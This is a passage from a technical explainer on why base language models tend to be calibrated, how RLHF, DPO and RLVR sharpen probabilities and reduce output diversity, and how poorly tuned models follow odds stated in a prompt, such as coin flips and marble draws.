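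To calculate the factor for "It's", the model must estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer Canberra at all and how likely it is to do so after "It's". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute the probability that its reply will end up in the top group, both at the start and after each token, then a small extra circuit can carry out any adjustment in the family. The calculation depends only on the spread of the model's own answers, not on which answer is correct.

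From this they predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. This includes direct answers to factual questions but not long mathematical reasoning, where the model usually can't forecast the result until it has worked through the steps. Base models were indeed miscalibrated on such reasoning, but the theory does not explain why they were underconfident rather than overconfident.

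Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly, using Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the same three styles of answer to GSM8K questions. For each combination of model and style, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model, to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. The models whose adapters came closest to that distribution also had the lowest calibration error. The test covers one model family and one set of questions, so it supports the condition but doesn't show that it holds generally.

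### Proof and conjecture

Only the first step in this argument, that a model is calibrated if and only if no adjustment in the family would lower its loss, has a full proof.

The second link is an assumption that base models have already made every loss-lowering adjustment that is easy for them to learn. The theorem about slightly larger networks supports this, but it applies to networks that reach the lowest loss possible for their size. Developers train language models in many small steps from a random start and stop when the budget runs out or the held-out loss stops improving, and nobody has proved that this finds every easy gain. The assumption is still much weaker than assuming a perfect model.

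The third link is that the adjustments are easy to learn when the model can predict its own answers. The proof about the extra circuit shows that a slightly larger model could make these adjustments, but whether training would find that model is again an open question. Nakkiran and colleagues present the whole chain as a conjectured mechanism, based on their experiments.

Every version of the argument requires training with a proper loss, so it applies to pretraining and SFT but not to training on rewards or preferences.

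### Limits of the guarantee

The loss is an average over the training text, so the argument only covers questions that resemble that text. Besides a low overall loss, Nakkiran and colleagues need the model's loss on each test set to be hard to reduce further. This is plausible if the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. They would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, but the largest models Kadavath and colleagues tested were well calibrated even there. A model can therefore be calibrated where the theory doesn't guarantee it.

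Kalai and colleagues use birthdays to show that a model calibrated to its training text makes mistakes even when that text has none. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. No pattern connects a person to a date, so a calibrated model that has not learned someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, and sampling usually produces a wrong one. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would be badly calibrated to the text.

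A model can also be calibrated while knowing very little, like the model that gives every MMLU option a probability of 0.25. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated token by token, but they write mostly gibberish.

Errors that cancel out across prompts can also survive training. A model might have a confidence of 0.6 on all its history and geography questions, but be right on 80% of the history questions and 40% of the geography questions. If there are equally many of each, it is right 60% of the time, so no adjustment that depends only on confidence can lower its loss, but one that also depends on the subject can. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* considers adjustments that depend on the input as well as the prediction. It shows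 that a large enough network, trained to a low enough loss, is calibrated within every group of inputs that a small network can pick out.

Subjects like history are easy for a model to pick out, but an individual prompt may be too rare to have much effect on the average loss. Suppose a certain kind of request makes up one in a billion of the positions in the training text, and the model gives an option 0.7 where the text has 0.6. Correcting this lowers the average loss by 0.023 billionths of a nat, so pretraining gives almost no direct incentive to get such a request right. If the model does get it right, it probably learned to do so from similar text.

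### Small errors over long outputs

In pretraining, the model always predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own samples. If it samples a slightly odd token, the training text covered the resulting context less well, so the next prediction is likely to be worse.

We can check for this by comparing the model's average loss per token on human text with the entropy per token of the text it generates, which is its average loss on its own writing. If the model's uncertainty is about right, the two should be equal. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call this condition entropy calibration in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. It is a loose requirement because it compares only averages, but base models still don't meet it. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that the entropy of generated text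 rose dramatically with length in both transformers and recurrent networks.

In the worst case, a low loss on each token does little to limit the mismatch over a whole text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) restates a bound from the 2019 work on how large this mismatch can be over $T$ tokens when the average error per token, measured as KL divergence, is $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1/T$, or a thousandth per token for a text of a thousand tokens, the bound is larger than the greatest entropy a text of that length can have, so it rules nothing out. Actual models may do far better than this worst case.

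Cao and colleagues measured the mismatch in base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia), the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. In the models' own text, the entropy per token started close to that loss and then climbed. Generated passages with very high entropy were incoherent, and those with very low entropy were repetitive or copied the training data.

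Larger models barely reduced the mismatch for ordinary text. It scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for Wikipedia and stories, and −0.3 for code. Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of rare tokens, in which everything the generator writes after producing a token it saw only once in training has high entropy. Human text has a very long tail of rare words, so more training data keeps adding new ones and the chance of producing such a token hardly falls. Code has a shorter tail. At a power of −0.1, which is typical of what they found for text, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data.

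The drift is probably consistent with the claim that pretraining leaves no easy gains, because it is hard to correct. Changing the temperature of the distribution over whole texts would correct the entropy without raising the loss, but that requires a sum over every possible text, which no computer can carry out. Cao and colleagues prove that a token-by-token correction also exists, provided that something can predict how much entropy will follow each candidate token. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every token, and they call it impractical. The gain is hard to reach for much the same reason as with free-form answers, since the model would have to forecast its own output. Ahmed and Singh's decoding method approximates the correction by estimating the entropy of the next few tokens for a handful of candidates at each step.

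Instruction tuning also lowered the entropy calibration error in two of the three families with tuned versions, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It seemed to raise the error in Llama 3, but the researchers suspect this came from a faulty setup of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Sharpening, which concentrates a model's probabilities on the likelier tokens, can explain both this improvement and the damage that post-training does to calibration on questions. Base models generate long texts with too much entropy, so sharpening brings the entropy closer to the loss. On short factual answers, their probabilities were already about right, so sharpening makes them overconfident.

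However, the tuned models had a higher loss on human text than their base versions. Lowering the temperature of base models below 1 also raised their loss, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy instead of too much. The models' probabilities had moved away from those of human text even where the two averages came closer together.

The drift should have little effect on a random choice that the model makes in its first token after a human-written prompt, because the entropy is close to the loss at the start of a generation. It is more likely to affect a choice that follows a long stretch of the model's own writing. Cao and colleagues tested continuations of articles, stories and code, so the size of that effect is unknown.

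## Why does post-training make the probabilities more extreme?

Pretraining and SFT minimize cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. RLHF and RLVR instead maximize the model's average reward, which is highest when the model gives only its best answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the effect. How extreme the probabilities become depends on the size of the penalty, which answers the reward favors, and how long training continues.

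### Expected reward is linear in the probabilities

Suppose a user asks for a drink to order, and the model answers "tea" with probability $q$ and "coffee" otherwise. A reward model scores tea 0.6 and coffee 0.4. The expected reward is

$$J(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is a straight line with a slope of 0.2, so the reward keeps rising until the model always outputs tea. The slope of the cross-entropy loss, by contrast, reaches zero at the true frequency. If both drinks had a reward of 0.5, the line would be flat. An even split would then get the same reward as always outputting tea, so the reward would not keep the model at an even split.

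With any number of answers, the expected reward is $\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward. Since $r(y)$ does not depend on how often the model gives that answer, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that faulty rewards contribute to collapse but do not fully explain why it persists under careful tuning.

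By the same arithmetic, rewarding correct answers works against calibration to truth. Suppose a calibrated model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.7 on a set of two-option questions, and that option is correct 70% of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, sampling from these probabilities earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while always giving the preferred option earns 0.7. Even a fully accurate reward therefore favors an overconfident model that gives its preferred option every time.

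More extreme probabilities suit many uses. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia wants the model's best answer every time, not a wrong one in 30% of cases. Korbak and colleagues accept that in translation or summarization we may care only about the single best output, but they add that a full distribution is also valuable because it lets us measure the model's uncertainty.

A reward can favor an even split if it depends on more than one answer. Suppose the model tosses a coin twice in separate conversations and gets a reward of 1 if the results differ. If it says heads with probability $q$, the expected reward is $2q(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.5$. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, suggest scoring groups of samples for this reason but did not test it.

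The straight line shows where training leads but not how fast. Let $z$ be the difference between the model's scores for tea and coffee. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $z$ is the reward gap times $q(1-q)$. At $q = 0.98$ this slope is less than a tenth of its value at $q = 0.5$, so training slows down as the model approaches certainty and may stop well before reaching it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes part of the loss of entropy to another cause, variance that accumulates over many training steps and gradually degrades the distribution that training aims for, whatever algorithm the developer uses.

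### The penalty for leaving the starting model

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence between the new model and the one it started from, multiplied by a number $\beta$. The starting model is normally the SFT version, and the formula is the same if it is the base model. With $p_0$ for the starting probabilities, the objective is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

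Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, write the reward as $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and combine the logarithms:

$$J(p) = \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{p(y)} = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

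The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only maximum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the result was already known in other fields. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

For two answers, the formula multiplies the starting odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the starting model outputs tea and coffee equally often and the rewards are again 0.6 and 0.4, so $\Delta = 0.2$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the odds become $e^1$, or 2.7 to 1, and the model outputs tea 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$ the same small difference in reward makes the odds $e^4$, or 55 to 1, and the model outputs tea 98% of the time. A small enough $\beta$ makes the higher-reward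 answer nearly certain however small the difference, while a very large $\beta$ leaves the starting probabilities almost unchanged.

With $\beta = 0.2$, the reward minus the penalty is 0.500 for an even split, 0.524 for 73% tea and 0.461 for 100% tea. The penalty therefore prevents complete collapse, but it preserves an even split only if the rewards are exactly equal.

The penalty also does little to stop the model from dropping an answer altogether. Suppose tea and coffee are equally likely under $p^*$, and the model always says tea. Then $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which at $\beta = 0.05$ lowers the reward by only 0.035. In SFT, a model that gave no probability to half of the example answers would have an infinite loss. This is because the SFT loss is averaged over the examples, while the penalty is averaged over the model's own answers, so an answer that the model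 never gives adds nothing to it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes training with the penalty as mode-seeking and SFT as mode-covering. It also explains that developers don't simply switch to mode-covering training because that would require samples from $p^*$, which nobody can draw efficiently.

Real training does not necessarily end at $p^*$. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in actual RLHF runs. The formula is most useful for showing which way a given reward pushes the probabilities.

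### Sharpening and new preferences

Post-training can make probabilities more extreme in two ways, with different consequences for a model that has to choose at random. The first is to sharpen the distribution by raising every probability to a power $\gamma$ above 1 and rescaling them to sum to 1, as a temperature of $1/\gamma$ does. At $\gamma = 2$, a 60/40 choice becomes 69/31, while ties and the ranking of the options don't change.

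Post-training can also introduce a new preference, as when the reward for tea turned an even split into 73/27. A new preference can even reverse a ranking. If the starting model said coffee 60% of the time, the same reward gap at $\beta = 0.2$ would put tea ahead with 64%. Sampling at temperature $T = \gamma$ undoes sharpening exactly, but changing the temperature cannot restore an even split that a new preference has broken. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 corrected most of their RLHF assistant's miscalibration, so much of the change in that model was probably sharpening.

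Rewarding correct answers can sharpen the probabilities even when the reward is unbiased. When a calibrated model is unsure which option is right, it can raise its average reward by shifting probability towards the option it already considers more likely. In the example with confidence 0.7, $\gamma = 2$ raises the confidence to 0.84 and the average reward from 0.58 to 0.64. A network can do this for all questions at once by scaling up its scores, which requires no new knowledge. Such a general change might well carry over to prompts that were never part of the training, such as a request to toss a coin. This hypothesis would explain why collapse appears on tasks that nobody rewarded.

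Sharpening alone doesn't seem to explain how tuned models handle stated odds. Jang and colleagues asked models to draw from distributions given in the prompt and measured the total variation distance between 200 draws and the target. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 of a 70/30 target but missed a fair coin by 0.41, which corresponds to a 91/9 split. The base version missed the coin by only 0.05. Sharpening correct probabilities would leave the coin even and push the 70/30 choice towards certainty, the reverse of the tuned model's results. The researchers used different prompt formats for the two versions, and strong sharpening can greatly increase an imbalance in the base probabilities, but a single value of $\gamma$ is unlikely to produce both of the tuned model's results.

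### What the rewards favor

A preference for typical text among the people who rate answers can sharpen a model through the reward. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, assumes that the learned reward is the true quality of an answer plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. If raters like familiar wording, $\alpha$ is positive. Inserting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

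$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. For answers of equal quality, training only sharpens the probabilities, so a model that tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time before training will tell it 69% of the time afterward.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so a difference in helpfulness had to come from something else. Raters tended to prefer the answer with the higher probability under a base model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

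The bias seems real in these data, but its size in the formula is uncertain. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly for a long reply. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or completeness, and clearer writing may be more probable under a base model. Part of $\alpha$ would then reflect quality rather than a preference for typical text.

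Collapse can also occur when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual assumption that the odds of a person preferring one answer to another are $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the rewards differ by only 0.04, but training without a penalty still leads to a model that always gives the first answer. Xiao and colleagues call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

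The KL penalty doesn't fix this, because it pulls the model towards its starting point rather than towards the distribution of people's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and the starting model already says apples 80% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the model's 4 to 1 odds by people's 7 to 3 odds, so the trained model says apples 90% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, it says apples 96% of the time. Stopping early would leave the model between its starting point and this biased target.

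Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The optimum is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which gives exactly the 70/30 split whatever the starting model's probabilities. They had to restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language, because an entropy bonus also rewards nonsense. The KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so a large gap remained. Even a model that matched the preferences exactly would simulate a fair coin only if raters liked "heads" and "tails" equally.

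*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* extends preference collapse to factual questions. It argues that a model that has learned to strongly favor one reply over another will also strongly favor one of the letters A to D, whether or not that letter is correct. The preference-trained models in its tests had an ECE between 14% and 20%. These results fit the explanation, but general sharpening would produce the same overconfidence, and the tests don't separate the two.

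Reward models also favor answers that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took the better answer from each pair in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies, one with a confidence score from 7 to 10 appended and the other with a score from 0 to 3. A widely available reward model based on Llama 3 rated the confident copy higher 2,884 times and the unsure copy higher 89 times. The bias was nearly as strong for the worse answers, at 2,598 to 374.

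Stated confidence could even outweigh answer quality. Without confidence scores, the reward model rated the worse answer above the better one in 231 pairs. When Leng and colleagues gave the worse answer a high score and the better one a low score, it did so in 1,754 pairs, more than half. A second model, trained with DPO, showed a much weaker bias of 1,780 to 1,205 on the better answers.

This bias can explain why assistants say they are highly confident, but it doesn't directly explain why they give the letter A a probability of 0.99. A reward for writing "Confidence: 9" raises the probability of the token "9" in that position, and Leng and colleagues didn't examine whether it also affects the choice of answer.

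### Which stage does the damage?

SFT minimizes cross-entropy, as pretraining does, so it should do little harm to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two tuned versions from the Zephyr family fits this. The version with SFT alone stayed fairly close to the base model, while the version that also had DPO did not.

Training with the DPO loss can cause this harm. DPO uses the formula for $p^*$ in reverse, treating $\beta \ln(p/p_0)$ as the reward of an answer, and trains the model so that these rewards predict which answer people preferred. If 60% of people prefer answer 1, the loss is lowest when the difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. To reach that difference, the model must multiply its odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is a factor of 58, which turns an even split into 98/2. Preference datasets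 often contain each pair of answers only once, with one winner. The loss for such a pair keeps falling however far apart the probabilities move, and only the end of training or the influence of other examples stops them.

Jang and colleagues obtained a different result with OLMo-2 7B, from the generation before Olmo 3. They tested the released version from each stage on five stated distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and three choices among five options. The average distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO each increased the distance by about 0.09, and RLVR increased it by about 0.03. The stages ranked in the same order with a second random seed.

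The base model received a plain prompt with three solved examples and the tuned versions received their chat template, so the rise at SFT might come from the layout. To check this, Jang and colleagues used the plain prompt throughout and added different fractions of SFT's weight changes to the base model. The distance was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.254 with half of it, and 0.317 with all of it, which is almost the same as with the chat template. Adding 125% of the change, which goes beyond the released SFT model, raised the distance to 0.410. The change in the weights therefore caused the rise in this case.

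In the same test on Qwen2.5 7B, the distance rose from 0.198 to 0.459, and the average probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85. The instruction-tuned model did worse with its chat template, reaching 0.540, as it does on MMLU. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining from the same base on a very large amount of mostly code, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model, so further training isn't harmful in itself. Its effect depends on the training data and objective.

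The results for Mistral and OLMo-2 are compatible because the studies measured different properties. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration to truth, which is an average over many factual questions. Jang and colleagues measured fidelity to a stated distribution, which depends on how the model responds to one particular kind of request. SFT can damage this fidelity while preserving calibration to truth. For example, if the training conversations include a few requests to toss a coin and the answer is "heads" in 80% of them, cross-entropy is lowest when the model says heads 80% of the time on such requests. A model that fits these examples perfectly therefore produces biased coin tosses. Such requests are so rare that the error would have almost no effect on average calibration.

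The examples in SFT often come from other AI assistants. If a teacher model nearly always picks the same number when someone asks for a random one, a student trained on its answers will learn to do the same. SFT can also cause overconfidence on factual questions if it makes several passes over a small set of examples. Each prompt usually has one example answer, so the training loss is lowest when the model memorizes that answer and gives it a probability of 1, even if the loss on new prompts is rising.

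Zephyr and OLMo-2 also used different examples and preference data, and neither group ran both measurements on the same models. SFT may also make random choice worse. The public description of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 mentions SFT but not RLHF, yet Jang and colleagues found that its distance from the stated odds was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base version.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, provide more direct evidence that the examples matter. They followed the 7B versions of Olmo 3 through two sequences of SFT, DPO and RLVR that used different data. The Think models learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the Think model after SFT, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. For each prompt in 15 tasks,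 they sampled 16 outputs and measured how different their meanings were. Unlike the other two measures, this one has no correct answers or target odds and shows only how varied the model's output is.

The table sets the distances that Jang and colleagues measured beside the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage.

| Stage | OLMo-2: distance from stated odds | Olmo 3 Think: diversity left | Olmo 3 Instruct: diversity left |
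|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 0.321 | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 34% | 39% |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | 38% | 34% |

The Think models lost most of their diversity at SFT and little afterwards, while the Instruct models also lost a good deal at DPO. Both sequences used the same methods, so one method alone doesn't explain the collapse. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large loss at SFT to the narrow set of teachers. The Instruct models regained diversity during SFT because they started from the collapsed Think model, so their 62% doesn't show how much diversity SFT would leave in a fresh base model.

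Less variety isn't always a loss, because some of the missing variety came from wrong answers. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, 38% of the decline remained when the researchers compared only correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among acceptable answers.

In both sequences each stage builds on the one before, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues tested this with six further models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, although the RLVR stage in Olmo 3 has no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective prevents collapse.

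The likely reason is that training didn't get far. On GSM8K, these models answered between 49% and 61% of questions correctly at the first attempt, about the same as the base model's 56%, while the finished Think model reached 93%. They also received no reward for most of the tested tasks, such as writing stories. The loss of diversity could be large when a verifiable reward was applied after SFT and DPO. In the Instruct sequence, that last stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct method.

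## Does calibration on factual questions make a model a fair coin?

Base models are usually well calibrated on factual questions, but that doesn't mean a program can rely on one to choose between two actions with equal probability when the prompt tells it to. A model can be perfectly calibrated on average and still heavily favor one action. Direct tests show that models often fail to match the odds given in the prompt.

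### Averages can hide a biased coin

Suppose ten prompts each describe a different weighted coin. Five of the coins land heads 90% of the time, and the other five 10% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every prompt is perfectly calibrated, because heads comes up in half of all the tosses. But on every prompt, its probabilities are a total variation distance of 0.4 from the correct ones.

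Errors can also cancel out when the coin is fair and the model is biased. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 prompts. Ten of them describe the toss of a fair coin, where its top answer, heads, is right five times. The other 90 are factual questions, and its top answer is right on 85 of those. That makes 90 correct answers out of 100, so the point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, although sampling from the model on the coin prompts gives heads 90% of the time.

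dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, compares two forecasters of a fair coin. One always predicts 50%, while the other always predicts 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't determine what probability a forecaster should give to a particular toss.

A factual question also has no odds for the model to match, and a probability of 0.7 only describes how unsure the model is. When the prompt states the odds, the model has to use them and override whatever it learned in training. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this ability in-context steerability and distinguish it from recalling knowledge. They tested it in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as predicting a person's answer to a survey question from that person's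 earlier answers.

Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy on these tasks in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Post-training can therefore improve one ability while damaging the other, and a good score on factual questions is weak evidence that a model will follow stated odds.

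### People are poor at being random

A base model that matches its training text reproduces the way people write about chance, including any tendency to have tossed coins land heads more often than tails. Lovering and colleagues note that numbers ending in 5 are more common in large training datasets than numbers ending in 7, so a model may favor some digits even when asked for a random number.

In a comment on dynomight's post, Sune argued that if a model continues a story many times, the share of continuations with a given ending should be a good forecast, but only if the stories in the training data aren't biased towards certain endings. Another commenter, justinpombrio, pointed out that if people always rounded probabilities to the nearest 10%, a base model would round them too.

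Lovering and colleagues used a version of matching pennies to measure how badly people randomize. In each round one player chooses heads or tails and the other tries to guess the choice, so the chooser does best by picking at random. Ten volunteers with technical backgrounds played 44 games of 100 rounds as the chooser. Their opponent was a program that looked at the player's last four choices and guessed whichever choice had most often followed that sequence earlier in the game.

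Someone who chose at random would win half the rounds, but the volunteers won only 33%. Only 7% of the volunteers' sequences passed a statistical test of whether the choices in a sequence are independent of each other, compared with 98% of sequences from Python's random number generator. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o won between 33% and 40% of their rounds, so they were about as predictable as people, although more of their sequences passed the test (19% to 43%).

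The study was small and recorded what people do when they try to be random, whereas a base model learns from what people write. The three GPT models had also been through post-training, which could have made them predictable for other reasons. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Van Koevering and Kleinberg that language models copy human biases in coin flips and often amplify them.

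Some text contains random draws, such as lottery results and the output of computer programs. A model that matches such text should spread its probability evenly there. But a plain-English request to choose one of two actions doesn't look much like a table of lottery results, so the model may not spread its probability evenly between the two.

### Answers that aren't among the options

A base model can also give much of its probability to text that makes no choice. After "The color of the shirt was", a writer might continue with "red" or "blue", but also with "a", "not" or "very". Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model can't put all its probability on valid answers in pretraining, because the text could continue in many other ways.

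Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.25 to heads, 0.15 to tails and 0.6 to everything else. A program that discards the other continuations and draws again gets heads 62.5% of the time. One that counts everything except "heads" as tails gets heads 25% of the time. The odds therefore depend on both the model and how the program handles invalid answers.

### Marbles, trees and intervals

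Lovering and colleagues tested directly whether models follow the odds in a prompt. They wrote about 200,000 prompts of three kinds:

- The marble prompts gave the numbers of two colors in a bag, or of two colors of shirt in a pile, and ended just before the color that someone picked at random.
- The word problems used other pairs, such as a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars in which lightning strikes one tree.
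- The interval prompts asked for a number drawn evenly from a short range, such as 2 to 4.

The tests covered the base and tuned versions of eight open models (Llama 3.1 8B, three Mistral models, two Yi models and two Gemma 2 models) and four tuned GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Probabilities were read directly instead of estimated by sampling, and those for different spellings of an option, such as "red" and "Red", were added together. The tuned models were also instructed to match their probabilities to the numbers in the prompt.

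The distance in the table is effectively the straight-line distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. When two options have all the probability between them, it is 1.41 times the total variation distance.

| | Marbles | Word problems | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on valid options, base models | 0.30–0.54 | 0.42–0.63 | 0.82–0.96 |
| Probability on valid options, tuned open models | 0.54–1.00 | 0.69–1.00 | 0.78–1.00 |
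| Entropy of the correct odds | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 2.27 bits |
| Average entropy lost from base to tuned | 0.50 bits | 0.36 bits | 1.19 bits |
| Distance from the correct odds, all tuned models | 0.30–0.55 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.22–0.71 |
| Distance of a fixed 70/30 rule | 0.15 | 0.17 | n/a |

On the marble prompts, the base models gave about half their probability or less to the two colors. Tuning mostly fixed this, but it also concentrated the probability on one of the options. After tuning, the open models' entropy was only 47%, 42% and 55% of the correct value on the three kinds of prompt. In an extreme case, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7% when the correct probability was 50.3%. GPT-4o's average distance of 0.40 on the marble prompts corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.28.

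A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option and 30% to the other came closer to the correct odds than every tuned model, on both the marble prompts and the word problems. It does well partly because the correct odds have an average entropy of 0.81 bits, the same as a 75/25 split, so 70/30 is a good guess if you know only which option is more common. Lovering and colleagues also tried a baseline that ignores the prompt and picks a random split between about 27/73 and 73/27. It scored 0.27 on marbles and 0.29 on word problems, better than every tuned model, because the tuned models' probabilities were so extreme. On the word problems, part of the GPT models' error came from giving only about half their probability to the two options.

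The results for base models are harder to interpret because the score also penalizes probability that goes to other continuations. Their distances on the marble prompts, 0.47 to 0.60, were mostly larger than those of the tuned models. But if the correct odds are 75/25, a model that gives the two colors a total probability of 0.38, split in exactly the right ratio, still has a distance of 0.49. The interval prompts allow a fairer comparison because the base models gave at least 82% of their probability to valid numbers there. On those prompts, all eight base models, with distances of 0.13 to 0.21, were closer to the correct odds than their tuned versions.

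On the interval prompts, the most likely number got 28% of the probability in base models and 66% in tuned ones, when it should have been about 23%. The most likely number was the same before and after tuning in only 48% of cases, so tuning introduced new biases as well as sharpening old ones.

To check whether their wording had caused the results, Lovering and colleagues had GPT-4o write 500 introductions to put before the marble prompts and 500 new versions of the prompts, then retested three of the tuned models. The scores barely changed, except that two models did somewhat worse on the new versions.

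### Order, color and number

The probabilities depend on details unrelated to the odds. The table shows the probability that five tuned models gave to purple in two marble prompts. Both prompts list 51 marbles of one color and then 98 of the other, and they differ only in which color comes first.

| Model | 51 purple, 98 white | 51 white, 98 purple |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 96% |
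| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | 90% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 100% | 5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 91% |

Llama and Mixtral favored purple whether it was the rarer or the more common color. Yi chose the color that came first, which was also the rarer one in both prompts. GPT-4 Turbo chose the more common color almost every time, and GPT-4o also chose it too often.

Two prompts aren't enough to tell whether a model prefers the first option or the rarer one, so Lovering and colleagues tested every ordered pair of 11 colors with 100 pairs of numbers. The GPT models and Gemma 2 27B mostly chose the option with the higher number, while other models often chose the first or second option regardless of the numbers. Position and color also interacted. When white came second, GPT-4o mini tended to choose the first color, but when white came first, it tended to choose the more common one. With purple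 first and white second, it gave most of its probability to purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. Listing two options in a different order could therefore change which one this model chooses.

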